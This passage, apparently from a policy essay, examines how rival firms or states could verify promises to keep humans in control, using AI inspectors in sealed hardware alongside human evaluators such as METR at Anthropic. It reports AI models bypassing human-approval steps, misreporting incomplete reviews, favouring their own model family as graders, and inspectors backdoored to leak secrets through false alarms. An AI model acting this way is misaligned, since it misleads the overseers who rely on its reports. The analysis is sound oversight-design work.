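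Even without interference, a model usually keeps no memory of last month's work. If the rival asks about a closure in March, the model can consult only the records that its owner has kept and chosen to provide. The agreement could instead require the model to write a confession right after each major decision, and the firm to add it to the log whose hashes the rival receives. For example, the model might record that it needed a manager's approval before sending the closure notice, but sent the notice on Monday and got approval on Wednesday.

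An honest witness can also be wrong about its own conduct. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess to misbehavior when it came from confusion than when it was intentional. Using interpretability tools, Anthropic found cases in which a model took a consequential action the user had not asked for, while internally representing the user as having approved it. If the logistics firm's software made the same mistake, it could honestly testify that a manager had approved a closure when no manager had.

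The witness's confessions would therefore be most useful as leads. If the witness reports skipping an approval, an outside inspector can check the closure it names. If it reports no violations, the relying party has learned little, because the owner may have hidden the evidence from it or trained it not to confess. Barak and colleagues also note that a model might confess honestly to what people ask about but not to problems they didn't know to ask about. An outside inspector could suggest further questions and should give the final verdict.

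### When the inspector and the inspected system share an origin

An outside inspector may not be fully independent. The logistics firm might run its warehouses with a model from the same developer as the inspector. The inspector could then favour that model, share its blind spots or have weaknesses that the developer knows about.

Anthropic has measured favouritism of this kind. It asked Claude models to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, such as misleading output, and told the grader either that Claude had produced a transcript or that another frontier model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient by about 0.1 points out of 10 when told that the transcript was Claude's. It was the first Claude model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias. A difference that small would change a verdict only in very close cases. But the experiment measured only the effect of naming the author, and an inspector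 might also recognise a related model's writing style or see its mistakes as normal.

A model can still report unfavourable findings about a related one. Anthropic used Mythos 5 as both investigator and judge in its main behavioural audit of Mythos 5.1, and the audit found that the new model was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass steps that required human approval. But without a comparable audit by another developer's model, nobody can tell what Mythos 5 overlooked.

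Firm evidence leaves a judge less room for favouritism. Smyth and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to classify the agents' reports, but gave it a computed list of the files each agent had not opened. It classified at least 59 percent of each tested Claude model's incomplete reviews as misleading. An inspector with a list of closures that lacked prior approval would have similarly little room to protect a related system.

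Labels and lists don't help if the inspector's developer is also the party being inspected. It could train the inspector to pass any file that contains a secret phrase, and a proof that the agreed model gave the verdict would not reveal this. Two AI developers checking each other should therefore exclude both of their models. A third developer's model would remove that conflict of interest but might introduce another, because its developer may compete with both and gain if the inspection slows them down. An open model from an organisation with no stake in the agreement would be safer, if one were capable enough.

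The rivals could also test a candidate inspector for favouritism before choosing it. They would give it matched files in which systems from several developers had bypassed a manager in the same way, first with the developers' names and then without them. If it caught fewer violations by systems from its own model family even without the names, removing names would not solve the problem, and the rivals would need an inspector from another family.

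## What the inspected party must reveal

To find out whether the logistics firm's managers really examine warehouse closures, an inspector has to read the files on those closures. The files also contain rents, profit margins, customers' names and perhaps next year's plans, all of which the firm's rival would like to see. The fifth premise is that the verdict reveals no more than the parties agreed. If this premise is false, a firm that has kept its promise may still refuse inspection, and its rival will have trouble telling whether it is protecting its secrets or hiding a broken promise.

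### Too little access or too much

States have long faced this dilemma. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't by itself explain why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, because a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it. But the inspectors would also see things the state has reason to hide.

In one model of arms control, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. Monitoring has to expose cheating often enough to make it unattractive, which sets a minimum level of openness. But it must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather attack or build more weapons than keep the deal, which sets a maximum. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of openness will satisfy both sides. If monitoring revealed only whether the other state was complying, there would be no maximum,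 and the two states in the model would always reach a deal, however great the temptation to cheat.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships, which spies and newspapers could count, but not their armies or air forces, because limiting those would have required inspections. Britain opposed such inspections partly because they would have shown how poorly it had prepared its defences, and France might then have doubted Britain's promise to protect it. Saddam Hussein had a concrete reason to fear inspectors, because the office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also guarded him. The logistics firm has a similar problem if the messages that show who decided on a closure also show why.

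The repeated game between the two logistics firms can include this cost. Suppose that leaks from inspection cost each firm *L* a year, net of anything it learns about the other, for as long as the agreement lasts. With the same earnings as before, a firm does at least as well by keeping its promise when

*q* ≥ 2(1 − δ) / [δ(2 − *L*)].

If δ is 0.9 and leaks cost each firm 1 a year, the required detection rate doubles from about 11 to 22 percent. If leaks cost more than about 1.78, even certain detection is not enough to sustain the agreement. A more thorough inspection raises the detection rate *q*, but it can still undermine the agreement if it also raises the cost of leaks *L*.

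The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem in the 1980s, when they negotiated a ban on land-based intermediate-range missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later devised a sensor for the exit of a missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was a banned type but revealed no technical details of the others. Both sides came to see the risk to their secrets as mild, and they signed the treaty.

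Coe and Vaynman also consider a third party that inspects everything and reveals only whether a state is complying. This would remove the trade-off if each side could trust the third party to report cheating and keep spies out, but the United States reportedly penetrated the United Nations inspections in Iraq. AI developers have a similar fear of exposing trade secrets, so they will not let outside evaluators examine a model's internal computations, according to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*.

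### An inspector that forgets

An AI system might fill the third party's role better because the parties can erase what it has read. *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Trusted Capable Model Environment, in which a model works on private data from several parties under rules they have all agreed on. The environment must be stateless, so that the model retains nothing between tasks. The parties must also be able to verify that it controls exactly what information goes in and out. The model itself must be trustworthy and able to do the job.

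One of their examples is close to the inspector's task. A regulator wants to know whether a business stores customers' data insecurely, and the business wants to protect its secrets. They agree on a model, a prompt and two permitted outputs, "YES" and "NO". The model can read the company's code and database but cannot change them. A human auditor would remember the database and might later work for a competitor. Reading does not change a model's weights, so the parties can remove what it learned by clearing its working memory, provided nobody has kept a copy.

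An inspector that starts each week with no memory of earlier records can't notice that managers have refused fewer proposals each month since spring. The firm can solve this by keeping encrypted copies of the old records and supplying them again at each inspection, although this gives the inspector more to read.

Cryptographers have ways to answer questions about private data. In secure multi-party computation, several parties jointly calculate a result from their private inputs, and each learns only the result. Andrew Yao introduced the problem in 1982 with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their wealth. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing why. Both methods come with mathematical guarantees, but someone must first express the question as an exact calculation. Checking whether the approval is dated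 earlier than the closure only requires comparing two numbers, but nobody knows how to write "Did the manager seriously consider keeping the warehouse open?" as a formula.

The parties could run a whole language model inside a multi-party computation, but it would be extremely slow. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites a system that takes about five minutes per token with a seven-billion-parameter model. A 130-token explanation would take nearly 11 hours. Proofs such as FlashProve's also avoid the need for a formula, because they prove that a certain model gave a certain answer. With these proofs, the firm runs the inspector on its own machines, so its files never leave the building, but it can also watch the inspector work and learn what arouses suspicion.

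Shumailov and colleagues accept that a model offers weaker guarantees than cryptography, and they found that it can also be poorly suited to precise questions. They asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, a model from 2024, to check whether colourings of small networks gave any two neighbours the same colour. Its accuracy was only 35 percent, and it recognised 14 percent of the correct colourings. It did better at writing code to check them. Newer models are far more capable, but an inspection should still use ordinary code to check dates and signatures, and use the model for the messages and notes that code can't interpret.

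### Running the inspector in a sealed environment

The parties need a computer that neither of them can look into or tamper with. A trusted execution environment is a hardware-isolated part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the machine's owner. It can produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program it is running. The rival requests one by sending the machine a fresh random number. The hardware hashes the program, combines the hash with the random number and signs the result with a secret key that it protects. The rival confirms the signature with the matching public key, which the manufacturer vouches for, and compares the hash with that of the agreed program. The random number prevents the firm from replaying an old attestation.

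Attestation does not prove that the evidence is true. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that a trusted computer can ensure that data came from a particular source, but not that the source was right.

*auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a working prototype of the whole procedure. The two logistics firms could adapt it to check whether a named manager with the power to refuse examined each sampled major decision before it took effect.

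1. Both firms sign a plan that lists the inputs, the model, the wording of every question, the code and the permitted outputs. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a companion paper, specifies that questions outside the plan never run and that any change needs new signatures from both sides.
2. The trusted execution environment starts up, attests to its program and publishes an encryption key. Only the environment holds the secret key that can decrypt the files.
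3. Each week, the two sides randomly choose six major decisions. The inspected firm encrypts the records of those decisions and sends them in.
4. Ordinary code checks the hashes and dates. An open model then reads the tickets, transcripts and messages, and answers the agreed questions about each decision, such as whether the manager saw any evidence that the software had not written.
5. A fixed program reduces the answers to "yes", "no" or "cannot tell" and sends that to the rival. It tells the inspected firm which decision caused a "no", then erases everything else.

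Sampling six decisions a week gives 312 a year. If 1 percent of the firm's recorded major decisions bypassed a manager, the year's sample would very probably include at least one of them.

The prototype has run example plans from start to finish on real hardware of this kind. In one, a user uploads her conversations with a chatbot, and an AI company may ask only what share of them are about work. The company receives only the totals, not the text. But the demonstration lets anyone sign in as both parties and see both sides' data, and nobody has seriously tried to break it. The demonstration shows that two parties can carry out the procedure, but it isn't yet evidence that their secrets would be safe.

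The cost of secure hardware no longer looks like a serious obstacle. *Attestable Audits* (2025) tested an earlier system that ran AI safety benchmarks in Amazon's secure enclaves and published signed results. Running the benchmarks this way cost 2.2 times as much as on an ordinary processor and 21.7 times as much as on a graphics chip. Some newer graphics chips have their own secure modes, and Duddu and He cite measurements that put the slowdown at less than 7 percent. In their own tests, attestation added less than 0.2 percent.

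### Appeals and the ledger

The inspector will sometimes accuse a compliant firm, so the prototype includes appeals. The reasoning is that some evidence should disprove a false accusation, and the accused firm has a strong incentive to find it. The firm can correct an error in the records and rerun the check, or propose another question whose answer would clear it. Both happen inside the secure environment under agreed rules, so the rival doesn't see the evidence.

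If "it" in the message "it's happening anyway, just sign it" referred to a different closure, the firm could submit the earlier messages in the conversation and ask the model which warehouse the two managers were discussing. An appeal would be less help to an experienced manager who properly approved a simple plan in 40 seconds with the note "agreed". The evidence that she had thought about it may exist only in her memory, so somebody would have to interview her.

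A dishonest firm could abuse appeals by submitting one small change after another until something passed. The prototype therefore records every appeal, including rejected ones, in a permanent public ledger. A long series of failures there would distinguish a cheat from an honest firm making an occasional correction.

But the ledger can also leak information. When an appeal succeeds, a model inside the environment writes a summary of a few words, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." Five words from a vocabulary of a thousand can carry about 50 bits of information, almost as much as a year of weekly yes-or-no verdicts. The firms could instead have the model choose from eight standard reasons, which would reveal at most three bits per appeal.

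### How much a verdict can carry

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information. If a fixed program releases one answer a week, at most 52 bits can leak in a year, no matter what the inspecting model has read or how badly it behaves. Leaking a one-terabyte AI model at that rate would take about 150 billion years.

The limit is less comforting for small secrets. A bid of up to 131,000 dollars, to the nearest dollar, fits in 17 bits, so a year's verdicts could carry three of them. The limit also depends on everything the rival can observe:

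- Allowing "cannot tell" as a third answer raises it to about 82 bits a year. A run that fails without an answer would count as another possible output.
- If the answer can arrive at any minute of the day, its timing can carry about 10 more bits each week, ten times as much as the yes or no. The program should therefore release it at a fixed time.
- Four yes-or-no follow-up questions after each yes-or-no verdict, such as whether the inspector left any file unread, raise the limit from 52 to 260 bits a year.

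Follow-up questions are still worth asking because they expose misleading reports. But the answers should be as short as the verdict. Any longer explanation should go only to the inspected firm.

Free text is much harder to control. Duddu and He showed this by running three small open models in secure hardware and letting one party ask questions about another's documents. The hardware protected the data from the machine's operator, but the models could still repeat it in their answers. When the researchers asked questions designed to extract protected details, two models revealed them almost every time, and the third did so in 49 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the task.

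Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such questions and had another model check each answer, rewriting it if necessary. Leaks fell to 5 percent or less on average in every test. But they counted only the names, places, dates, email addresses and phone numbers that an automatic tool had marked as sensitive. A firm's pricing strategy is none of these, so a system like theirs could reveal it without it being counted as a leak. Restricting answers to a fixed list is much safer between rivals.

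They also found that a system can leak secrets through the way it works. A longer answer takes longer to write, so an observer could estimate its length from the time taken. To prevent this, the researchers made every answer take equally long. An observer who saw which records the system opened could identify a relevant one 63 percent of the time. Having the system read every record in a fixed order cut this to 5 percent, but reading them all becomes impractical above about 100,000 records, which the logistics firm would reach after 25 days of 4,000 approvals. Random samples largely avoid this kind of leak, because the choice of records doesn't depend on what is in them.

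### When a false alarm is the message

Even a one-bit answer can leak valuable information if the inspector works for the rival. Suppose the rival has secretly trained the inspector to answer "no" whenever the files show that the firm plans to cut its prices. The firm gets a "no" despite complying fully. It appeals and wins, but the rival already knows about the price cut. Attestation would not expose this, because the agreed program did run.

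The parties can limit such signals by replacing any inspector that raises more than a set number of false alarms, such as three a year. There are 23,479 ways to place up to three "no" answers among 52 weeks, so the inspector could then send at most about 14.5 bits a year instead of 52, which is still enough to warn of a few price cuts.

A stronger defence is to use five models from five independent developers, and to report a breach only if at least three of them find one. One corrupted model then cannot trigger a report alone. If each model had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt, the chance that three or more were corrupt would be less than 1 percent. The program that counts the votes must keep them secret, because a published tally would let each model send a signal through its vote.

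A corrupted model could still decide the outcome when two of the four honest ones raised a false alarm. If each honest model did so independently in 5 percent of weeks, this would happen about one week in 74. It would probably happen more often, since models with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. Models trained on the same data, or on each other's outputs, may also pick up the same hidden flaw. Before relying on the vote, the parties should measure how often the five models are wrong about the same files.

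Voting also makes closed models more acceptable as inspectors, because a firm that trusts at least three of the five developers doesn't need to trust the others. Shumailov and colleagues point out that full attestation in practice requires open models and open code, but that an open model lets a cheat practise against a copy. With closed models, the hardware can still attest that the same weights ran each week, though neither rival can examine them.

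### What the firm still has to show

Even a perfect one-word verdict requires the firm to disclose some things, mostly before the inspection starts.

- The firm has to say where it makes decisions. The plan must name the offices, accounts and software that can close a warehouse, or the inspector won't know what to ask for. The rival has to approve the plan, so it learns roughly how the firm works.
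- The inspector needs a route into live systems. A firm that chooses its own files can leave out the bad ones, so the inspector should be able to query the systems directly. But any connection is also a possible way in for an attacker. Read-only access reduces the danger, but withholding an approval to see whether an order still goes out requires more than that.
- The inspector needs enough context to interpret the records. It has to know that "NW2" is a warehouse, that a certain director can overrule the manager who signed, and that the firm settles some closures at a Monday meeting. This can stay inside the secure environment, but somebody has to work out what the inspector needs to know.

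Under the prototype's plan for repeated audits, an independent human evaluator would get access to a company's data and part of its code, decide which questions were worth asking, and set up the automatic checks. The evaluator would also return periodically to confirm that the checks still covered the systems in use. The company would therefore have to trust at least one outsider with much more information than a weekly yes or no, though the evaluator need not work for the rival.

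The verdict itself can also reveal a secret. If the firm has quietly handed its decisions to AI, the rival learns from a "no" that the firm considers the technology good enough to make them. No technical design can remove this risk, which the firm accepted when it signed, much as Britain would have accepted the exposure of its weak defences by admitting inspectors.

### Why states have more reason to distrust the hardware

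The main known weakness of trusted execution environments is the side channel, through which a machine's physical behaviour, such as its timing, power use or electromagnetic emissions, leaks information even if its software is secure. Researchers have found several side channels, and Duddu and He exclude them from the scope of their design. Shumailov and colleagues also reported in 2025 that Nvidia's H100 and H200 graphics chips did not protect data in their own memory as processors do and had no built-in way to guarantee that they had erased it, so an operator might have to isolate the chips and turn them off and on again.

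The parties also have to trust the manufacturer. A company that controls the signing keys could vouch for a machine that isn't secure, and so could anyone who stole those keys. Two logistics firms may accept that risk. They probably already rent computers from the same cloud provider, neither is likely to have a laboratory for attacking chips, and a firm harmed by a leak could sue.

Rival states can't rely on any of that. One of them may have legal power over the manufacturer, and both have intelligence agencies that could spend years on a single machine. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. A leak could also do much more damage, since a state can't restore secrecy through the courts after an enemy learns where its forces are.

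States might therefore prefer hardware they can check themselves. Shumailov and colleagues imagine a chip with one open model permanently built in. The parties would compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints and put it in a metal cage that blocks radio signals. MIRI's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* describes such chips as theoretically possible but too inflexible for the AI industry, which changes its models constantly. Inflexibility could matter less for an inspector that reads a few files a week, although each upgrade would require a new chip.

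*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that needs no digital component trusted by both sides. Its evaluation environment relies on repeating the computation, cross-checking the results and physically monitoring the equipment. According to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, which presents the same design, zero-knowledge proofs will probably replace the repetition if they become practical.

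Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties would build, maintain and guard together, with neither able to see the other's data. The inspected state would first commit to its records by handing over their hashes, then reveal the records only inside the centre, where agreed programs would check them. The centre could serve many agreements at once. But each state would have to send its most sensitive files to a building that its rival helped build.

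## How AI inspectors compare with human inspectors

The sixth premise is that an AI inspector would do the job better than people, or be more acceptable to the parties. Human inspectors have visited nuclear plants and missile bases for decades, and in 2026 outside evaluators began to work inside an AI company with access much like an employee's.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow AI development. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees. He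 committed Anthropic to the proposal without waiting for its rivals, and called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported the proposal, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive such access. The team has six people, who have company computers, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI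 Tools* (2026) reports. Anthropic wants evaluators who have expertise in testing frontier models, hold no equity in the company, and do not depend on it financially.

METR's November assessment of Anthropic's research shows what a small team can do. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on it from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. About nine of the eleven weeks had passed before Anthropic announced the new access. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic could decline individual requests and that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself.

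METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lorica (2026) cautions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the finding may not extend to messier work.

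Readers cannot check most of this themselves. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. In return, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material. A rival reading the assessment therefore has to trust a judgment without seeing what supports it, much like a firm that receives an AI inspector's verdict.

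Even so, the evaluators found an understatement that a yes-or-no check would probably have missed. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and called a higher figure plausible. Chan and Huamani quote METR, which read both versions, as concluding that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

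### Who speeds up the work and who decides

METR asked whether Anthropic's progress had accelerated and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. This is close to asking who makes the decisions, but the two questions can have different answers. If the logistics firm's software drafts every closure plan in an hour instead of a week, AI accounts for all of the speedup even if managers still make every decision carefully. A firm that lets software approve closures by itself might not speed up at all if its landlords and lawyers take as long as before.

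METR came closest to addressing human control when it reported its understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training. That limits how much Anthropic could have delegated to AI, but it doesn't show that the people involved understood what they approved. Anthropic's researchers also described "signs of life" suggesting that such contributions might come soon.

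*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study by the company's own economists, found that by August, interactive AI agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so many started building tools to monitor the agents instead.

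An embedded evaluator could follow this up without new technology. They might pick 20 recent changes to how the company trains its models, find out who approved each one, and ask those people what they had read and what they would have done if the agent had been wrong. METR did not set out to do this in its assessment, but a team with employee-like access probably could.

### What the White House Accord leaves open

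Six rival companies have already promised to let outsiders assess them. On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
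2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord is voluntary. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start". The accord would also need two additions before it could relieve the pressure to delegate. First, rivals would need to see a verdict when deciding whether to keep their own promises, but the fourth layer sends findings to each company's own board. Second, auditors would need to check whether people make the important decisions, which the controls don't require because they concern the behaviour of models.

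Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord also doesn't define who may carry out the external assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls it now examines, or agree on a scope so narrow that it excludes the main risks. This gap is real, but Desai's proposed remedy, which includes accreditation, should be read with care, because Desai heads Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and would benefit from stricter requirements for assessors.

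Two rivals can close most of this gap by specifying the inspector, its scope and its permitted connections in their own agreement. They would also have to agree on whether an AI system can count as the independent evaluator.

### Is METR independent enough?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) answers the title question with a flat no. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic published its terms, but most of the objections don't depend on those terms.

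The most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI lab staff. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to step aside. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It accepts no cash from AI companies but accepts free tokens, which those companies sell. SE Gyges also traces ten million dollars of METR's recent funding to a foundation whose main donors invest in Anthropic.

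Finally, Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time, whereas a bank can't shut out its supervisors, who work for the government and have legal authority.

METR's published work is the best evidence against the charge that it would go easy on friends. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR agreed both times that the risk of catastrophe was low, which is arguably the conclusion Anthropic cares about most, but an evaluator merely protecting a friend would have had little reason to publish the criticisms.

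METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it could presumably survive without Anthropic's tokens. The total doesn't address SE Gyges's concern about where donors invest.

Cotra, who works at METR, offers a more general answer. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, outsiders can judge the reasoning for themselves and need only trust that the evaluators aren't lying, so a company would gain less from picking a friendly evaluator. But this answer is weakest where Anthropic redacted the evidence that mattered most, and two rivals would want to redact even more.

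Changing the law is the only good answer so far to the problem that an inspector's access can be revoked. Rivals could make that access more secure by contract, for instance by treating it as a breach to expel an inspector.

An AI inspector would avoid some of these problems. It has no friends at the company and no hope of a job there, and the parties can run as many copies as they can afford. But if the inspected developer supplies the model and the computers, the inspector depends on that developer far more than METR depends on free tokens. The inspected party can also disconnect an AI inspector as easily as it can cancel an evaluator's badge. Questions about the inspector's independence would therefore concern the companies that trained it and run it, rather than its friends and finances.

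### Managed access and quotas in nuclear inspection

Nuclear inspectors have long had to work with hosts who want to show some things and hide others. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare a state's records with their own measurements of nuclear material at the sites it has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered a secret Iraqi nuclear programme that these checks had missed. States responded with the Additional Protocol, a 1997 model agreement that lets inspectors visit many more places.

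The protocol also permits managed access, under which a state can protect commercial or other sensitive information as long as inspectors can still reach a credible conclusion. For example, it can cover equipment, which usually leaves the outline visible. The logistics firm could similarly black out customers' names. It would have more trouble redacting rents and profit margins, because a manager's reasoning about them may be the only evidence that the manager thought about the closure, and removing it may leave nothing useful to inspect.

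New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited long-range nuclear weapons and allowed each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a missile while covers hid their design. The two countries stopped inspecting in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and better inspectors would not have saved the inspections because Russia no longer wanted them. The treaty expired in February 2026.

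Its quota shows how little inspection an agreement may need. Suppose a human inspector visits the logistics firm 18 times a year and examines one randomly chosen decision each time. If 1 percent of decisions bypass a manager, the inspector has a 17 percent chance of finding at least one of them in a year. In the repeated game between the two firms, a chance of about 11 percent was enough. Reading all 18 files at six minutes each would take less than two hours. Reading the 312 decisions in a year of the prototype's weekly samples would take about 31 hours, which would leave most of the year for interviews.

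So for an ordinary commercial promise, the volume of records is a weaker argument for AI than it first appears. AI would be more useful when even a few violations matter, or when inspectors have to search a whole archive for an undeclared process. It would also help if the firm refused to let any outside person read its files.

### People and AI compared

The table compares the two kinds of inspector as they stand in late 2026. The last column shows how well each comparison is supported.

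| | People | AI inspector | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A team the size of METR's could read about 11,000 files in 11 weeks | Could read every file, with more mistakes on complicated ones | Arithmetic, and tests on similar work |
| Speed | Days or weeks | Minutes or hours | Evidence |
| Cost | About 3,000 dollars to read 300 files, at 100 dollars an hour | Less than 20 dollars to prove its answers on 300 files | Measured for AI, assumed wage for people |
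| Memory of secrets | Nobody can erase it | The parties can erase it if no copy survives | Argument, with early prototypes |
| Bribery and pressure | Open to money, job offers, threats and friendship | Open to misleading records, hostile instructions and secret training | Mostly argument for people, some evidence for AI |
| Interviewing | Can earn trust and talk in private | Can put the same questions to everyone | Argument |
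| Noticing the unexpected | Can follow a hunch into an unplanned area | Often misses the most important finding | Some evidence, none on human control |
| Physical presence | Can walk into a meeting or a warehouse | Needs cameras, sensors or a person to help | Plain fact |
| Legal accountability | Can lose a licence or face a lawsuit | Only its developer or operator can | Mostly argument, as courts have little experience |
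| Acceptance by both sides | States and AI companies have let them in | No known case between rivals | Evidence for people only |

AI inspectors can cover far more material than human inspectors. METR's team worked roughly 1,100 hours, enough to read 11,000 files if it had done nothing else. A company whose agents write 2,000 files a minute would produce that many in five and a half minutes. But the best evidence on how well AI reads comes from tax cases, software tasks and research work, so the coverage row reflects how much AI can read more than how well it judges what it reads.

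The row on memory needs care because outside evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed in August that one group of attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models in March and another had probed its systems in May. The second group tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group saw anything sensitive, but it considered both incidents near-misses. An evaluator that used an AI inspector in a sealed environment would not need to store a company's secrets at its own office, though the existing prototype's security is largely untested.

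AI inspectors are probably harder to bribe than human inspectors, but their advantage is smaller than it may seem. A corrupt company would have to approach human inspectors one by one, and any of them could report it. A sentence that fools one AI inspector will probably fool every copy, and no copy will remember the attempt later unless the parties have kept a record.

It is harder to compare AI and human inspectors as interviewers. METR spoke to about 15 people, and its staff could choose those who knew the most. If evaluators picked 15 employees at random, and 1 percent of the staff knew about a hidden process, they would have a 14 percent chance of picking somebody who knew. An AI inspector could interview all the employees in an afternoon. But an employee who fears the boss may not want to type an accusation into a system that the company helped to install, and might tell a human inspector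 in an informal conversation. No experiment has compared AI and human inspectors on this point.

Human inspectors are better at choosing where to look. For unreleased models, METR usefully recorded when each became available to most of Anthropic's employees, which placed them on the same timeline as public models. Someone had to realise that this date mattered before asking an AI system to collect it. AI systems may learn to recognise what matters too, but in Epoch's tests they still relied on first attempts and struggled to identify key findings.

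### Combining the two

The parties can use both human and AI inspectors. The IAEA already combines people with machines, using cameras and seals to monitor nuclear material between visits. Desai describes a commercial example in which two organisations have paired an established type of security audit with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

At the logistics firm, human evaluators from a neutral organisation would first learn how closures happen in practice. They would interview managers and junior staff, sit in on the Monday meeting, and follow a few closures from the first suggestion to the last power bill. Suppose they learn that regional directors can close small warehouses through the property department, whose software the firm forgot to declare. They would add that software to the list of systems to inspect and write questions about it. The AI inspector would then run the agreed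 checks every week until the human evaluators returned to update the list, as in the prototype's plan for repeated audits.

How often they return matters a great deal. Let λ be the average number of new, undeclared ways to make a decision that appear each month, and let people return every *T* months and find all of them. The share of time in which at least one is open and unchecked is

1 − (1 − *e*^(−λ*T*)) / (λ*T*).

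If a new route appears every 20 months on average, λ is 0.05 per month. The firm then has an unchecked route about 25 percent of the time with yearly visits, and about 7 percent of the time with visits every three months. These figures are too optimistic if people overlook some routes, or if the firm knows the dates and closes the routes before each visit. The evaluators should therefore arrive at unpredictable times.

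The AI inspector could also request a visit from human inspectors if somebody new gained permission to approve closures, or if a lease ended without a matching approval. They would then investigate the flags that the AI could not resolve. Even at the company with a million decisions, reviewing the flagged files would take 510 hours, less than half the time METR's team spent at Anthropic.

This design gives up some secrecy because at least a few people learn a lot about the firm. But they would learn less than permanent staff, and the firm could insist on a neutral employer and a ban on working for competitors. Anthropic has already accepted a comparable risk with six METR employees.

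The AI's weekly "yes" could also make human visits seem unnecessary. After two quiet years, the firms may cut costs by sending one evaluator for a day instead of three for a week. If the directors had moved their decisions to a group chat, the AI would still be checking the property software, and its honest, accurate answers would not cover those decisions. The agreement should set a minimum for human visits at the start, while both sides still see the need for them.

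The mixed design also means the sixth premise is false as a claim about replacing people. AI is better at repeating known checks and forgetting what it read, while people are better at working out which checks to make. If the parties can accept a few trusted people in the building, using both will probably work better than using either alone.

### Does an AI check on human control defeat its purpose?

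Two firms might promise each other not to let software close a warehouse, then let software judge whether they have kept that promise. This might seem foolish, because the inspector's verdict can end the agreement, which may matter more to both firms than any single closure. If they accept every verdict without question, they have handed an AI system a major decision of the kind they agreed to keep for people.

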